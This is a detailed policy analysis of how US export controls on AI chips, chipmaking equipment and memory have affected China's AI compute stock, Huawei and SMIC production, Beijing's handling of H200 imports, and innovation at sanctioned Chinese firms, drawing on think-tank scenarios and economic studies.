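The simplest way to estimate the missing world is to assume that China would have kept the share of Nvidia's sales it had before October 2022. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, puts that share at 26 percent. It estimates that Nvidia made about 60 percent of American AI chips in 2024 and 63 percent in 2025, judging by the company's share of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. With the world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the calculation is:

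Nvidia chips in China = 20 million × 0.63 × 0.26 = 3.3 million

Without export controls, China's stock of foreign chips would have been 3.3 million instead of 1.9 million. Adding the actual stock of 0.9 million from Chinese companies gives 4.2 million, 1.5 times the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk counted. If Nvidia's share of the world stock is as low as 60 percent or as high as 67 percent, the result is 1.4 or 1.6 times.

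This describes the world in which only chip sales are free, since it keeps Chinese production as it was. Its weakest number is the 26 percent. IFP describes it as Nvidia's "revenue share from China", which suggests the revenue of the whole company, including graphics cards for computer games. China's share of AI chips alone may have been higher or lower. Even an exact figure for 2022 would say little about 2024 and 2025, when Nvidia produced most of the chips in the stock and American companies multiplied their orders. Chinese firms would have had to increase theirs just as fast to keep a constant share. The result changes considerably with other shares:

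| China's share of Nvidia's output | China's stock without chip controls (H100-equivalents) | Multiple of the actual stock |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 2.8 million | 1.0 |
| 20 percent | 3.4 million | 1.2 |
| 26 percent | 4.2 million | 1.5 |
| 35 percent | 5.3 million | 1.9 |
| 45 percent | 6.6 million | 2.3 |

If China's share without controls had been 15 percent, smuggling, renting and legal purchases of weaker chips would have made up for the entire loss. If it had been 45 percent, which IFP uses for a China that stockpiles chips with state support, the controls would have cut China's stock by more than half. The uncertainty about the actual stock matters nearly as much. With a share of 26 percent, China would have had between 0.9 and 2.3 times its actual stock, depending on where that stock falls in ChinaTalk's range.

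The sum also leaves out several things:

- Chinese firms could have bought from AMD too, and might have gone on renting chips abroad. Both would make the imagined stock larger.
- Nvidia and its suppliers might have built more capacity to serve China, so the world stock could have exceeded 20 million.
- Beijing might have limited purchases to protect Huawei, or Chinese firms might have lacked the money or the electricity. These would make the imagined stock smaller.
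- Competition from Nvidia could have reduced Huawei's sales, whereas free access to chipmaking equipment could have raised its output. The calculation assumes neither.
- H100-equivalents undervalue China's H20s for inference, so the controls reduced its capacity to serve users by less than its capacity to train models.

If 72 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents are in the United States, the American stock is about 14.4 million and China's is 2.8 million, a ratio of about 5 to 1. Suppose the extra 1.4 million for China had come from other buyers, three quarters of them American. The total stocks would then have been 13.4 million and 4.2 million, a ratio of about 3 to 1. On these assumptions the United States would still have had a large lead, which is further evidence that free chip sales alone would not have put China ahead in compute.

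### Nine scenarios for 2026

In October 2025, the US government was considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a chip with half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at about half the price. IFP estimated how much new compute the US and China would each acquire in 2026 under nine combinations of policy and market conditions. Its compute gap is the ratio of that year's additions and excludes chips that either country already had.

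The scenarios share three inputs. American companies produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, each worth about 3.8 H100-equivalents. Chinese companies produce 167,000. Of the American chips that do not go to China, 75 percent go to buyers in the United States and 25 percent to its partners.

The scenarios also depend on the elasticity of supply, which is how far production can grow when demand does. If supply is fully elastic, every chip for China is an additional one and nobody else gets fewer. If it is completely inelastic, every chip for China is taken from another buyer. IFP's results follow from one formula:

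gap = 0.75 × (6.89 − d) ÷ (x + 0.167)

Here x is the number of American chips that reach China, in millions of B300-equivalents, and d is the number that other buyers lose as a result. With elastic supply d is zero, and with inelastic supply it equals x. If China buys 26 percent of the 4.34 million that Nvidia planned to make, x is 1.13. The gap is then 5.17 ÷ 1.30, or 4.0 to 1, with elastic supply, and 4.32 ÷ 1.30, or 3.3 to 1, with inelastic supply. The other scenarios work in the same way:

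| Chips that reach China | Supply | US additions (million B300-equivalents) | Chinese additions (million B300-equivalents) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 5.17 | 0.17 | 31 to 1 |
| 4 percent of US output, smuggled | Elastic | 5.17 | 0.44 | 11.7 to 1 |
| 4 percent of US output, smuggled | Inelastic | 4.96 | 0.44 | 11.2 to 1 |
| 26 percent of Nvidia's output | Elastic | 5.17 | 1.30 | 4.0 to 1 |
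| 26 percent of Nvidia's output | Inelastic | 4.32 | 1.30 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 45 percent of Nvidia's output | Elastic | 5.17 | 2.12 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 45 percent of Nvidia's output | Inelastic | 3.70 | 2.12 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 45 percent of all US output | Elastic | 5.17 | 3.27 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 45 percent of all US output | Inelastic | 2.84 | 3.27 | 0.9 to 1 |

China acquires more than the United States only in the last case, where the ratio is about 1.1 to 1. That would require Google and Amazon, which mostly rent out their own chips instead of selling them, to supply China as freely as Nvidia would.

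IFP makes a slip in the elastic version of this extreme scenario. It writes that China buys 31 percent of the chips American companies had planned to make, but the published gap of 1.6 to 1 requires 45 percent. The two numbers are easy to confuse because, if companies planned to make 100 chips and made 45 more for China, those 45 would be 31 percent of the new total of 145. If China bought only 31 percent of planned output, the gap would be 2.2 to 1.

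The elasticity of supply affects the gap less than the amount China buys. Going from elastic to inelastic supply reduces the gap from 4.0 to 3.3, while raising China's purchases from 26 to 45 percent of Nvidia's output reduces it from 4.0 to 2.4. A chip that goes to China instead of an American buyer adds proportionally more to China's total than it takes from America's, because China's total is smaller.

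In practice, supply is neither perfectly elastic nor perfectly inelastic. Processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for a B30A use the same production lines as those for a B300, so supply is close to inelastic in a year when the factories are full, though less so over several years. IFP also calls supply inelastic when Chinese customers buy their own chips and stop renting from American cloud companies. The American total then falls because those companies need fewer chips, even though no factory is short of capacity. BIS's January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not reduce supply to American customers, but as IFP pointed out, it gives no method for determining this.

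Chinese production stays at 167,000 B300-equivalents in all nine scenarios. IFP got this figure by averaging two forecasts for Huawei, 62,000 and 160,000, and adding 50 percent for other Chinese firms. Both forecasts assume that the controls on chipmaking equipment remain, so the scenarios cannot show what would happen if China could also buy that equipment. The production figure strongly affects the most quoted result, the gap under a perfect ban, which is 56 to 1 using only the lower Huawei forecast and 22 to 1 using only the higher one. When China buys 26 percent of Nvidia's output, switching from the lower forecast to the higher one narrows the gap only from 4.2 to 3.8.

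Washington allowed H200 sales to China case by case. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calculated that the rule would permit about 890,000 chips. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026, partly because Beijing wants its companies to use Chinese chips. Forecasts that assume China buys as many chips as Washington permits can therefore be far too high.

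The IAPS brief also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It concludes that 890,000 H200s would increase China's processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 baseline. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the baseline cannot exceed about 360,000 H100-equivalents. It must be roughly what Chinese factories could produce in one year. The same chips would have added about 32 percent to the total processing power Chinese firms could use in spring 2026.

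### Two paths to 2030

Rhodium Group's December 2026 projection covers total chip stocks rather than yearly additions, and it includes chips that Chinese firms rent. Its two scenarios, a deal with China and strict enforcement, diverge quickly. Under the deal, the compute gap peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027. Under strict enforcement, the gap that year is 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. Chinese factories cannot expand much by then, so the difference in 2027 comes almost entirely from access to foreign chips.

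By 2030 Chinese production matters as well. Rhodium Group calls its growth the dominant variable towards the end of the strict scenario. The ratios seem to bear this out: fast growth cuts the 2030 gap from 17 to 1 to 5 to 1 under strict enforcement, but only from 5 to 1 to 3 to 1 under a deal. But ratios can mislead when one side is small. The same projections look different as Chinese compute per 100 units of American compute:

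| Chinese compute in 2030 per 100 units in the United States | Slow growth in Chinese production | Fast growth in Chinese production |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 20 | 33 |
| Strict enforcement | 6 | 20 |
| Difference between the policies | 14 | 13 |

A deal would give China about the same amount of extra compute over strict enforcement however fast Chinese production grows. Fast growth in Chinese production adds a similar amount, 14 units under strict enforcement and 13 under a deal. The calculation uses the same American stock in all four cases, which is a simplification because chips that China cannot get may go to American buyers.

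Whether Chinese production grows fast depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese manufacturers expand, although it also expects Nvidia to get much more computing out of each gigabyte.

### Why a perfect ban looks so much stronger than the actual controls

In IFP's smuggling scenario, 4 percent of American output reaches China, which cuts the gap in yearly additions from 31:1 to less than 12:1. American production is so much larger than China's that 4 percent of it is 276,000 B300-equivalents, well above the 167,000 IFP expects all Chinese companies combined to produce. Smuggling on that scale would more than double what Chinese firms could get from domestic producers alone.

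IFP's scenarios also leave out renting. No one has measured how much compute Chinese firms began renting in 2026, but suppose it equalled the million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk thinks they were already renting in the spring, or about 270,000 B300-equivalents. This is not an extreme assumption: the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, as You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, reports. With elastic supply, and compared with a China that buys 26 percent of Nvidia's output, the controls would then have these effects on one year's additions:

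| Controls in 2026 | Chinese additions (B300-equivalents) | Reduction compared with free sales | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sales | 1,300,000 | None | 4 to 1 |
| Ban with smuggling and renting | 710,000 | 45 percent | 7 to 1 |
| Ban with smuggling only | 440,000 | 66 percent | 12 to 1 |
| Perfect ban | 170,000 | 87 percent | 31 to 1 |

The estimated reduction in China's total stock by early 2026 is smaller still, at about a third (2.8 million H100-equivalents instead of 4.2 million). Besides smuggling and renting, Chinese firms had legally bought Nvidia's weaker chips for most of the period and kept the A100s they already had. IFP's perfect-ban scenario includes neither, since it describes a single year with no American chips.

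BIS tightened the controls in November 2026 by restricting remote access. Under the table's assumptions, ending all new rentals would lower China's yearly additions by about 270,000 B300-equivalents, and ending smuggling would lower them by about the same amount. If inspectors stopped only the rentals and Chinese firms replaced half of them with smuggled chips, the new rule would lower additions by only half as much as intended.

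## Would China have made more of its own chips, or fewer?

The estimate that China would have had 4.2 million H100-equivalents without the chip controls assumes that Chinese production would have stayed at its actual level. That is almost certainly wrong, but analysts disagree about whether China would have made more chips or fewer. Some argue that Chinese factories would have made far more AI chips if they could have bought EUV machines. Others argue that they would have made fewer, because the controls pushed Nvidia out of the market and gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. Both can be right, because the first argument is about controls on chipmaking equipment and the second is about controls on the chips themselves.

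### SMIC with EUV machines

Chris Miller, who wrote the semiconductor history *Chip War*, devised the AI Frontiers scenario in which SMIC becomes the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. The scenario has six steps, and only the blocked sale in the first is documented.

| Step | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC receives an EUV machine in 2019 | A sale that the Dutch government blocked | Documented |
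| SMIC buys many more | China's large purchases of other equipment | Inferred, plausible |
| Beijing pays for the expansion | Its earlier subsidies for chipmakers | Inferred, plausible |
| SMIC outproduces Samsung and Intel | No direct evidence | Inferred, weak |
| Western rivals invest less | Their behaviour in the market for older chips | Inferred by analogy |
| CXMT makes better HBM | A ban on selling it EUV and other advanced tools | Ban documented, effect inferred |

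The Dutch cancelled the export licence in July 2019 after the United States persuaded them to, according to Reuters reporting cited in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The same study shows that the three largest American equipment makers increased their sales faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024. Some of that growth came from Chinese firms stockpiling machines before the next round of controls, so it overstates what they would have bought without controls.

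Miller's ranking of SMIC above Samsung and Intel is harder to support. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) points out that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips reportedly work, compared with about 90 percent of TSMC's. Better machines would raise SMIC's figure, but nobody knows by how much.

Without any controls, SMIC would also have lost Huawei, its most important customer for advanced chips, at least until SMIC could match TSMC on price or quality. Huawei designs most of China's AI chips, and it used TSMC even when it had to order through shell companies. McGuire estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC unlawfully made nearly 3 million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Huawei could have placed those orders openly if there had been no controls, and China would have had more chips of Chinese design. The Chinese start-up Biren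 would have gained too. Its BR100 was allegedly the fastest AI chip when it was unveiled in 2022, but the restrictions on TSMC kept it from going on sale.

Memory matters as much as lithography. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. After the usual assembly losses, 1.5 million dies are enough for about 560,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, which use two dies each. More dies from a better-equipped SMIC would therefore have added few finished chips that year. But without any controls, Huawei could have bought its memory from SK Hynix or Samsung, so Miller's conclusion doesn't depend on CXMT's progress.

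### A protected market for Huawei

For decades Beijing pressed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but they mostly kept buying foreign ones, which were better. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, argues that the export controls led these companies to switch. A company that may lose access to Nvidia's chips next year has a reason to accept a worse supplier now. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, names Huawei as the main beneficiary, because it could expand its research and production while US controls shielded it from foreign competition.

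Software strengthens the argument. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which is twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to help Baidu, Tencent and other customers switch to it, and those customers find faults that Huawei can then fix. Few would have bothered to switch if they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

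The figures that advocates cite look impressive:

- Nvidia had about 90 percent of China's AI chip market before the controls and 50 percent by May 2025, according to its chief executive at the time. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to have half the market in 2026.
- Chinese firms' share of the country's market for chipmaking equipment rose from 10–15 percent before the controls to 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025.
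- Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own AI chips, which it compares to Nvidia's H20. At least nine Chinese companies have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000.
- Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to an opinion newsletter, Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*.

But market shares exaggerate the change. Suppose Nvidia sells nine chips in China and Huawei sells one. If Washington blocks eight of Nvidia's, Huawei's share rises from 10 to 50 percent even though it makes no more chips than before.

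Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 AI chips (the US Commerce Department) to 400,000 (people who know the company's plans). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and the proportion could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

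McGuire noticed that Huawei's published plans gave the 950 less processing power than the older 910C. One explanation is that TSMC made most or even all of the 910-series chips, and that Huawei had to design less powerful chips once only SMIC could make them. If so, Huawei's growth up to 2025 owed a great deal to a breach of the controls, and much less to the protection they gave it.

Huawei has since sped up its plans. It will launch one version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, in the first quarter of 2027 and another in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The training version will arrive three quarters earlier than planned. But Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei also admitted it cannot make enough chips to meet demand. While the shortage lasts, tighter controls on Nvidia lengthen Huawei's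 waiting list and may raise its prices, but they don't increase its output. Protection can raise output only later, if Huawei and its suppliers invest the money it brings in well.

### Self-reliance before the controls

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2018. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. Beijing began its largest effort in 2014 and 2015, and has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into it. According to CSIS's equipment study, the 2015 roadmap for Made in China 2025, the government's industrial strategy, called for Chinese firms to build immersion lithography machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030.

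Gregory Allen's equipment study uses the accounts of China's eight largest listed equipment makers. Their research spending had grown very rapidly since 2015, but its growth slowed somewhat after 2021, just as the controls became much stricter. If the controls had caused a boom, growth should have sped up. Allen suggests that the controls of 2018 to 2020 alarmed Chinese leaders and companies but left them access to foreign parts and expertise. By the time the 2022 and 2023 controls cut off that access, he suggests, enthusiasm was already near its peak. He also considers another explanation, that Chinese chipmakers may have bought fewer Chinese machines because they were stockpiling foreign ones. The data exclude Huawei's own equipment subsidiaries, which could be large.

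This history shows that American controls did not create China's ambition, but they may still have changed what Chinese chipmakers bought. Chinese equipment makers had received state support since 2014, yet their market share was still low in 2021 because chipmakers did not want their products. In September 2024, the research firm Bernstein still thought that China might miss its Made in China 2025 goals for equipment. A year later, by CSIS's figures, Chinese suppliers had passed the 30 percent target.

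Stockpiling probably explains part of that sudden rise. In 2023, when Chinese chipmakers were rushing to buy foreign machines, domestic suppliers had only 9.6 percent of the market by Allen's count, or 15 percent by Bernstein's. By mid-2024, the heads of two Dutch equipment makers, ASML and ASM, expected Chinese purchases to fall because customers had machines they hadn't yet installed. To use invented numbers, if Chinese suppliers' sales stayed at $4 billion a year while foreign suppliers' sales fell from $36 billion to $12 billion, the Chinese share would rise from 10 to 25 percent.

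The gains were also mostly in equipment for making older kinds of chips. Naura, a leading Chinese supplier, reportedly provides 60 percent of certain furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre production lines, but Huawei's AI chips need 7-nanometre lines. China has made much less progress towards self-sufficiency in chips overall. Chinese factories supplied about 30 percent of the chips used in China in 2025, against a target of 70 percent. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, now hopes to pass 70 percent self-sufficiency across the whole industry by 2028, with a network of more than 2,000 companies.

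### Solar panels and electric cars

Chinese companies succeeded in solar panels and electric cars without American export controls to spur them on, but foreign companies helped them. Tesla began a major push into Chinese manufacturing in 2018, and its Shanghai factory now gets more than 95 percent of its parts from within China. The suppliers that grew with Tesla also sell to its Chinese competitors, and most of its early Chinese employees reportedly work for those competitors. In solar power, China could buy all the production equipment it wanted, and it now dominates the production of that equipment too. Naura makes equipment for both solar cells and chips, yet China has done far better in solar. Allen attributes the difference mainly to chipmaking machines being much more complex.

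Western equipment makers taught Chinese chipmakers in a similar way until October 2022. They helped plan factories, install machines and solve production problems. Industry sources told CSIS that the equipment makers sometimes also did contract research on advanced processes for Chinese clients. Without controls, that help would have continued. This supports Miller's side of the argument, since it suggests SMIC would have had better machines and also learned faster.

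China succeeded in solar panels and electric cars without export controls, but that doesn't show that controls have no effect, and analysts chose these examples knowing they had succeeded. Chinese suppliers of chipmaking equipment also had subsidies and, until 2018, fairly open trade, but they remained small.

Allen argues that Beijing would seek independence whatever Washington did. If the United States offered China unlimited nuclear submarines, he says, Beijing would buy them, copy them and keep subsidising its own shipyards. That seems right about the government. Unlike nuclear submarines, though, most AI chips go to private companies, which overwhelmingly chose Nvidia before the controls. Beijing could have kept funding Huawei's research without Huawei ever winning many customers.

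### Opposite effects of different controls

The dispute is simpler if we consider the controls one at a time. Each row of the table below shows a scenario in which one control never existed and the others stayed in place.

| Missing control | More Chinese production | Less Chinese production |
|---|---|---|
| On Nvidia's and AMD's chips | | Huawei loses customers to Nvidia |
| On chipmaking equipment | SMIC makes more and better AI chips | Chinese equipment makers lose customers |
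| On TSMC's work for Chinese designers | Huawei and Biren sell more chips | SMIC loses orders |
| On high-bandwidth memory | Huawei finishes more chips | CXMT loses orders for its memory |

Some of the sharpest critics of the chip controls accept this distinction. ITIF, a Washington think tank that Castro now leads, argues that the restrictions on chip sales hasten China's rise, but it praises the equipment controls and wants the US to keep them, especially those on EUV machines (ITIF 2025). So these critics disagree with Miller less than the public debate suggests.

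If chip sales alone had been free, China would probably have made fewer AI chips. The last section estimated that China would have had 3.3 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips. If Nvidia had also kept its 90 percent of the Chinese market, the total would be roughly 3.3 ÷ 0.9, or about 3.7 million, with 0.4 million from other suppliers. Chinese companies actually produced 0.9 million. Free sales would then have given China 1.3 times its actual stock instead of 1.5 times. The 90 percent share is probably too high for later years, because Huawei's chips were improving and Nvidia could not supply every customer, so the true figure most likely lies between 1.3 and 1.5 times.

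If there had been no equipment controls either, China would probably have made more AI chips, perhaps many more. Miller doesn't estimate SMIC's output, and nobody else has produced a convincing estimate. The main reason to be confident of an increase is that Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, and it lacks the advanced production lines and memory that the controls withhold.

Without the controls, China might have made fewer chips of older kinds, such as those in cars and household appliances. CSIS found that the equipment controls changed what China bought more than how much it bought. Its chipmakers bought fewer advanced machines and more machines for making older chips. China now has about half the world's capacity for older chips, after expanding four times as fast as global demand between 2014 and 2025. It would have expanded massively anyway, but some of the money might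 have gone into AI chips instead.

The effect could also reverse with time. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML machines. If China can turn it into a reliable product, the equipment controls will have held back its chip production for years but given it a domestic supplier much earlier than it might otherwise have had one. The 2030 target for a Chinese EUV machine dates from 2015, however, so the controls would not be the only reason that supplier exists.

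### What China did when sales resumed

Since July 2025 the United States has twice allowed Nvidia to sell a banned chip in China. Chinese purchases did not recover quickly, which suggests that US restrictions were not the only thing holding them back.

When Washington stopped the sale of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company had to write off $5.5 billion. Three months later the Commerce Department said it would grant licences after all. Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the chip, citing security, and Nvidia stopped making it without selling any more, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). In September the Chinese internet regulator also barred ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies from buying another weakened Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, as Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us* reports.

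In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The US government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in July 2026 a senior Commerce official told Congress there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Most of the chips Nvidia shipped after that went no further than Hong Kong.

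| Stage | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| American allowance for ten companies | Up to about 1 million |
| In storage in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Beijing's possible total of import approvals | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Delivered to mainland China by early November 2026 | About 10,000 each to several large companies |

The top figure assumes that each of the ten companies had an allowance of up to 100,000 chips, the limit reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The other figures come from *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), which carries Reuters reporting from unnamed sources. Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to train models on the H200s they got and run the finished models on Chinese chips.

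Nvidia's recorded sales to China seem too small to explain the 600,000 chips reported to be in the Hong Kong stockpile. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and has since stopped shipping them. At $25,000 each, the low end of the price range for leading chips, that is fewer than 100,000 chips. Exports before the summer were minimal, so unless the reported stockpile figure is wrong, most of the stockpile must be chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold or that arrived some other way.

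Chinese companies clearly wanted more foreign chips than their government let in. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, or over $100,000 a chip. That was about three times the price a year earlier, even though hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia product that needs no licence, at a list price of more than $35 billion. These cards may not be delivered, since Beijing could still block them as it blocked the 6000D. But the sum is within the $25 billion to $60 billion that a million leading chips would cost, which weakens the earlier doubt that Chinese companies would spend on that scale.

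Beijing's reasons for holding the chips back are less clear. Just after the H200 announcement, McGuire wrote that its refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get something better. The two governments had bargained over chips before. SemiAnalysis reports that the US Commerce Secretary said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to restart Chinese shipments of rare earth minerals. But when Beijing was offered the far better H200, it kept most of those out too. It may be holding out for Nvidia's newest chips, but a year of refusals, while Chinese companies paid triple for servers, looks more like a real preference for Chinese suppliers.

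Brookings suggests that the H20 affair taught Chinese officials to distrust American supply. Washington had approved the chip, banned it and approved it again within a few years, so it would have been risky to build an industry on the H200. If this distrust is the main reason for Beijing's behaviour in 2026, that behaviour is a result of the controls, and without them Chinese companies could have bought American chips far more freely.

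But Brookings also notes that China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic payments market for years, although they had better networks, so that its own company, UnionPay, could grow. China did this with no American export controls to fear, and it might have protected Huawei in the same way once Huawei had a usable AI chip.

The years before October 2022 are the best evidence. Huawei had been selling AI chips since 2019 and Made in China 2025 was well under way, but Beijing still let Nvidia take about 90 percent of the market. If chip sales had never been restricted, Chinese companies would probably have bought large numbers of American chips, at least in the first few years. The stockpile in Hong Kong is a better guide to what would happen if Washington lifted the controls now. Chinese companies would order many chips, and Beijing would decide how many to let in.

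## What do company data and earlier embargoes show?

Few Chinese companies get as much help from Beijing as Huawei and SMIC, so economists have studied the accounts, patents and imports of many more firms to learn how American restrictions affect ordinary ones. They mostly agree that companies shrink when they lose access to American technology, but disagree about whether those companies then innovate more or less. Two older embargoes, on computers for the Soviet bloc and on Intel processors for Chinese supercomputers, show what can happen over a longer period.

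### A comparison with four numbers

Nearly all the company studies use difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form needs only four numbers. Suppose that firms filed these numbers of patents a year, on average:

| | Before the restrictions | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted firms | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Unrestricted firms | 80 | 120 | +40 |

The estimated effect is 30 − 40 = −10. The restricted firms filed more patents than before, but 10 fewer than if their filings had grown as much as the other firms' did. Someone who looked only at the restricted firms would conclude that the restrictions had helped them.

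The two groups can start at different levels, and economists compare their growth in earlier years to check whether they were on course to grow by the same amount. The estimate is also wrong if the restrictions affect the unrestricted firms. Suppose those firms gained 15 patents by taking over customers from restricted ones. They would otherwise have grown by only 25, so the true effect on the restricted firms is 30 − 25 = +5, and the estimate has the wrong sign. If they instead lost 15 patents because their research partners were in trouble, they would otherwise have grown by 55, and the true effect is 30 − 55 = −25.

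### Importers cut off in 2007

In 2007, the US began requiring a licence to export certain civilian goods to China if the exporter knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put them to military use. BIS had proposed to cover 77 product groups, but after a review it dropped 18 and restricted the other 59, which included some semiconductors. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 with firms that had imported some of the 18 but none of the 59. This is an unusually good comparison because both groups had been buying goods that Washington considered sensitive, so they were probably more alike than importers and other firms would be.

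| Outcome up to 2013 | Change relative to the comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Imports of the restricted goods from the United States | −89.5 percent |
| Imports of the same goods from all countries | −55.4 percent |
| Spending on research and development (R&D) | +49.1 percent |
| All patent applications | +41.3 percent |
| Patent applications related to the restricted goods | +65.1 percent |
| Sales | −3.4 percent |

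The firms replaced some, but far from all, of the American goods with imports from elsewhere. They also filed more patents on subjects unrelated to the restricted goods. The number of patents that the Chinese authorities later granted rose too, so the firms were probably not just filing copies of foreign inventions.

The result for patents is stronger than the one for R&D spending. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a very similar one, the rise in patents remained statistically significant but the rise in spending did not. There is still some doubt about the patent result, because BIS did not choose the 18 exempted product groups at random. It considered how useful each product was to the military, how much of it American firms exported and whether other countries sold it. Electrical machinery was one of the two largest categories among the restricted goods but not among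 the exempted ones, and the firms that imported it may have been about to increase their patenting faster anyway. However, the two groups of firms had developed alike before 2007, which counts against this explanation.

Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their related patent applications, but from a very low base. They went from about one application a year for every 50 firms to one for every 11, an increase of 0.07 per firm. The tax records that show who supplied whom begin only in 2014, seven years after the rule, so some of these suppliers may have won their customers after 2007 because they had developed a replacement. Including them would exaggerate how much a typical supplier responded.

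### Smaller companies with more patents

The Entity List is much harsher than the 2007 rule, since it covers nearly all American technology and BIS usually refuses licences. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared the accounts of 149 companies on the list with those of similar companies not on it between 2012 and 2024. On average, being put on the list reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. The revenue loss grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth, although only companies added before 2020 had been on the list for that long.

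Albertson and colleagues suggest several reasons why a company that loses supplies would also lose sales. Its products may get worse without American parts, it may be unable to fill its orders, or customers may avoid it because they consider it risky. The third reason has nothing to do with technology, so lost revenue cannot measure how much American technology mattered.

They also conclude that listing does not, on average, put companies out of business, because it did not significantly change the ratios that indicate whether a company can pay its debts. Their data cannot really show this, because they included a listed company only if it had published at least three years of accounts after its listing, which leaves out any that collapsed sooner. The 149 are also only about an eighth of the Chinese organisations on the list, and most are small, with average revenue of about 700 million yuan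 (roughly $100 million) before listing. Huawei spent 161.5 billion yuan on R&D alone in 2022 (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025, *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*), so an average across the 149 is almost no guide to Huawei.

Patents can rise while sales fall. In the 2007 study, the same group of firms filed 41 percent more patents and sold 3 percent less. A company that can no longer buy a valve from Texas may have to design its own and may patent the design. It gets its valve later, and perhaps a worse one. Its engineers have also spent a year replacing a part when, without the restrictions, they might have worked on a better product. The patent still has some value to China if the company goes on to sell its valve to others, but patent counts don't measure whether this happens. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra patents led to lasting gains in technology or productivity.

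### Why studies of the Entity List disagree

The 2007 study found more patents, but *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found fewer. It matched companies that were added to the Entity List between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies in the same sector that had similar patent histories. The listed companies went on to file 9.9 percent fewer patents. The drop was 14.0 percent when patents were weighted by citations from later patents, a rough measure of quality.

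The companies that filed fewer patents were those that had previously worked with American inventors, while companies without such partners filed as many as before or more. The 2024 paper attributed the decline "entirely" to companies with American partners, but Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025) changed this to "primarily" in a revised version. Listing therefore seems to have hurt innovation largely by cutting companies off from American inventors. A ban on selling chips would not necessarily do that, although the October 2022 rules did stop Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories.

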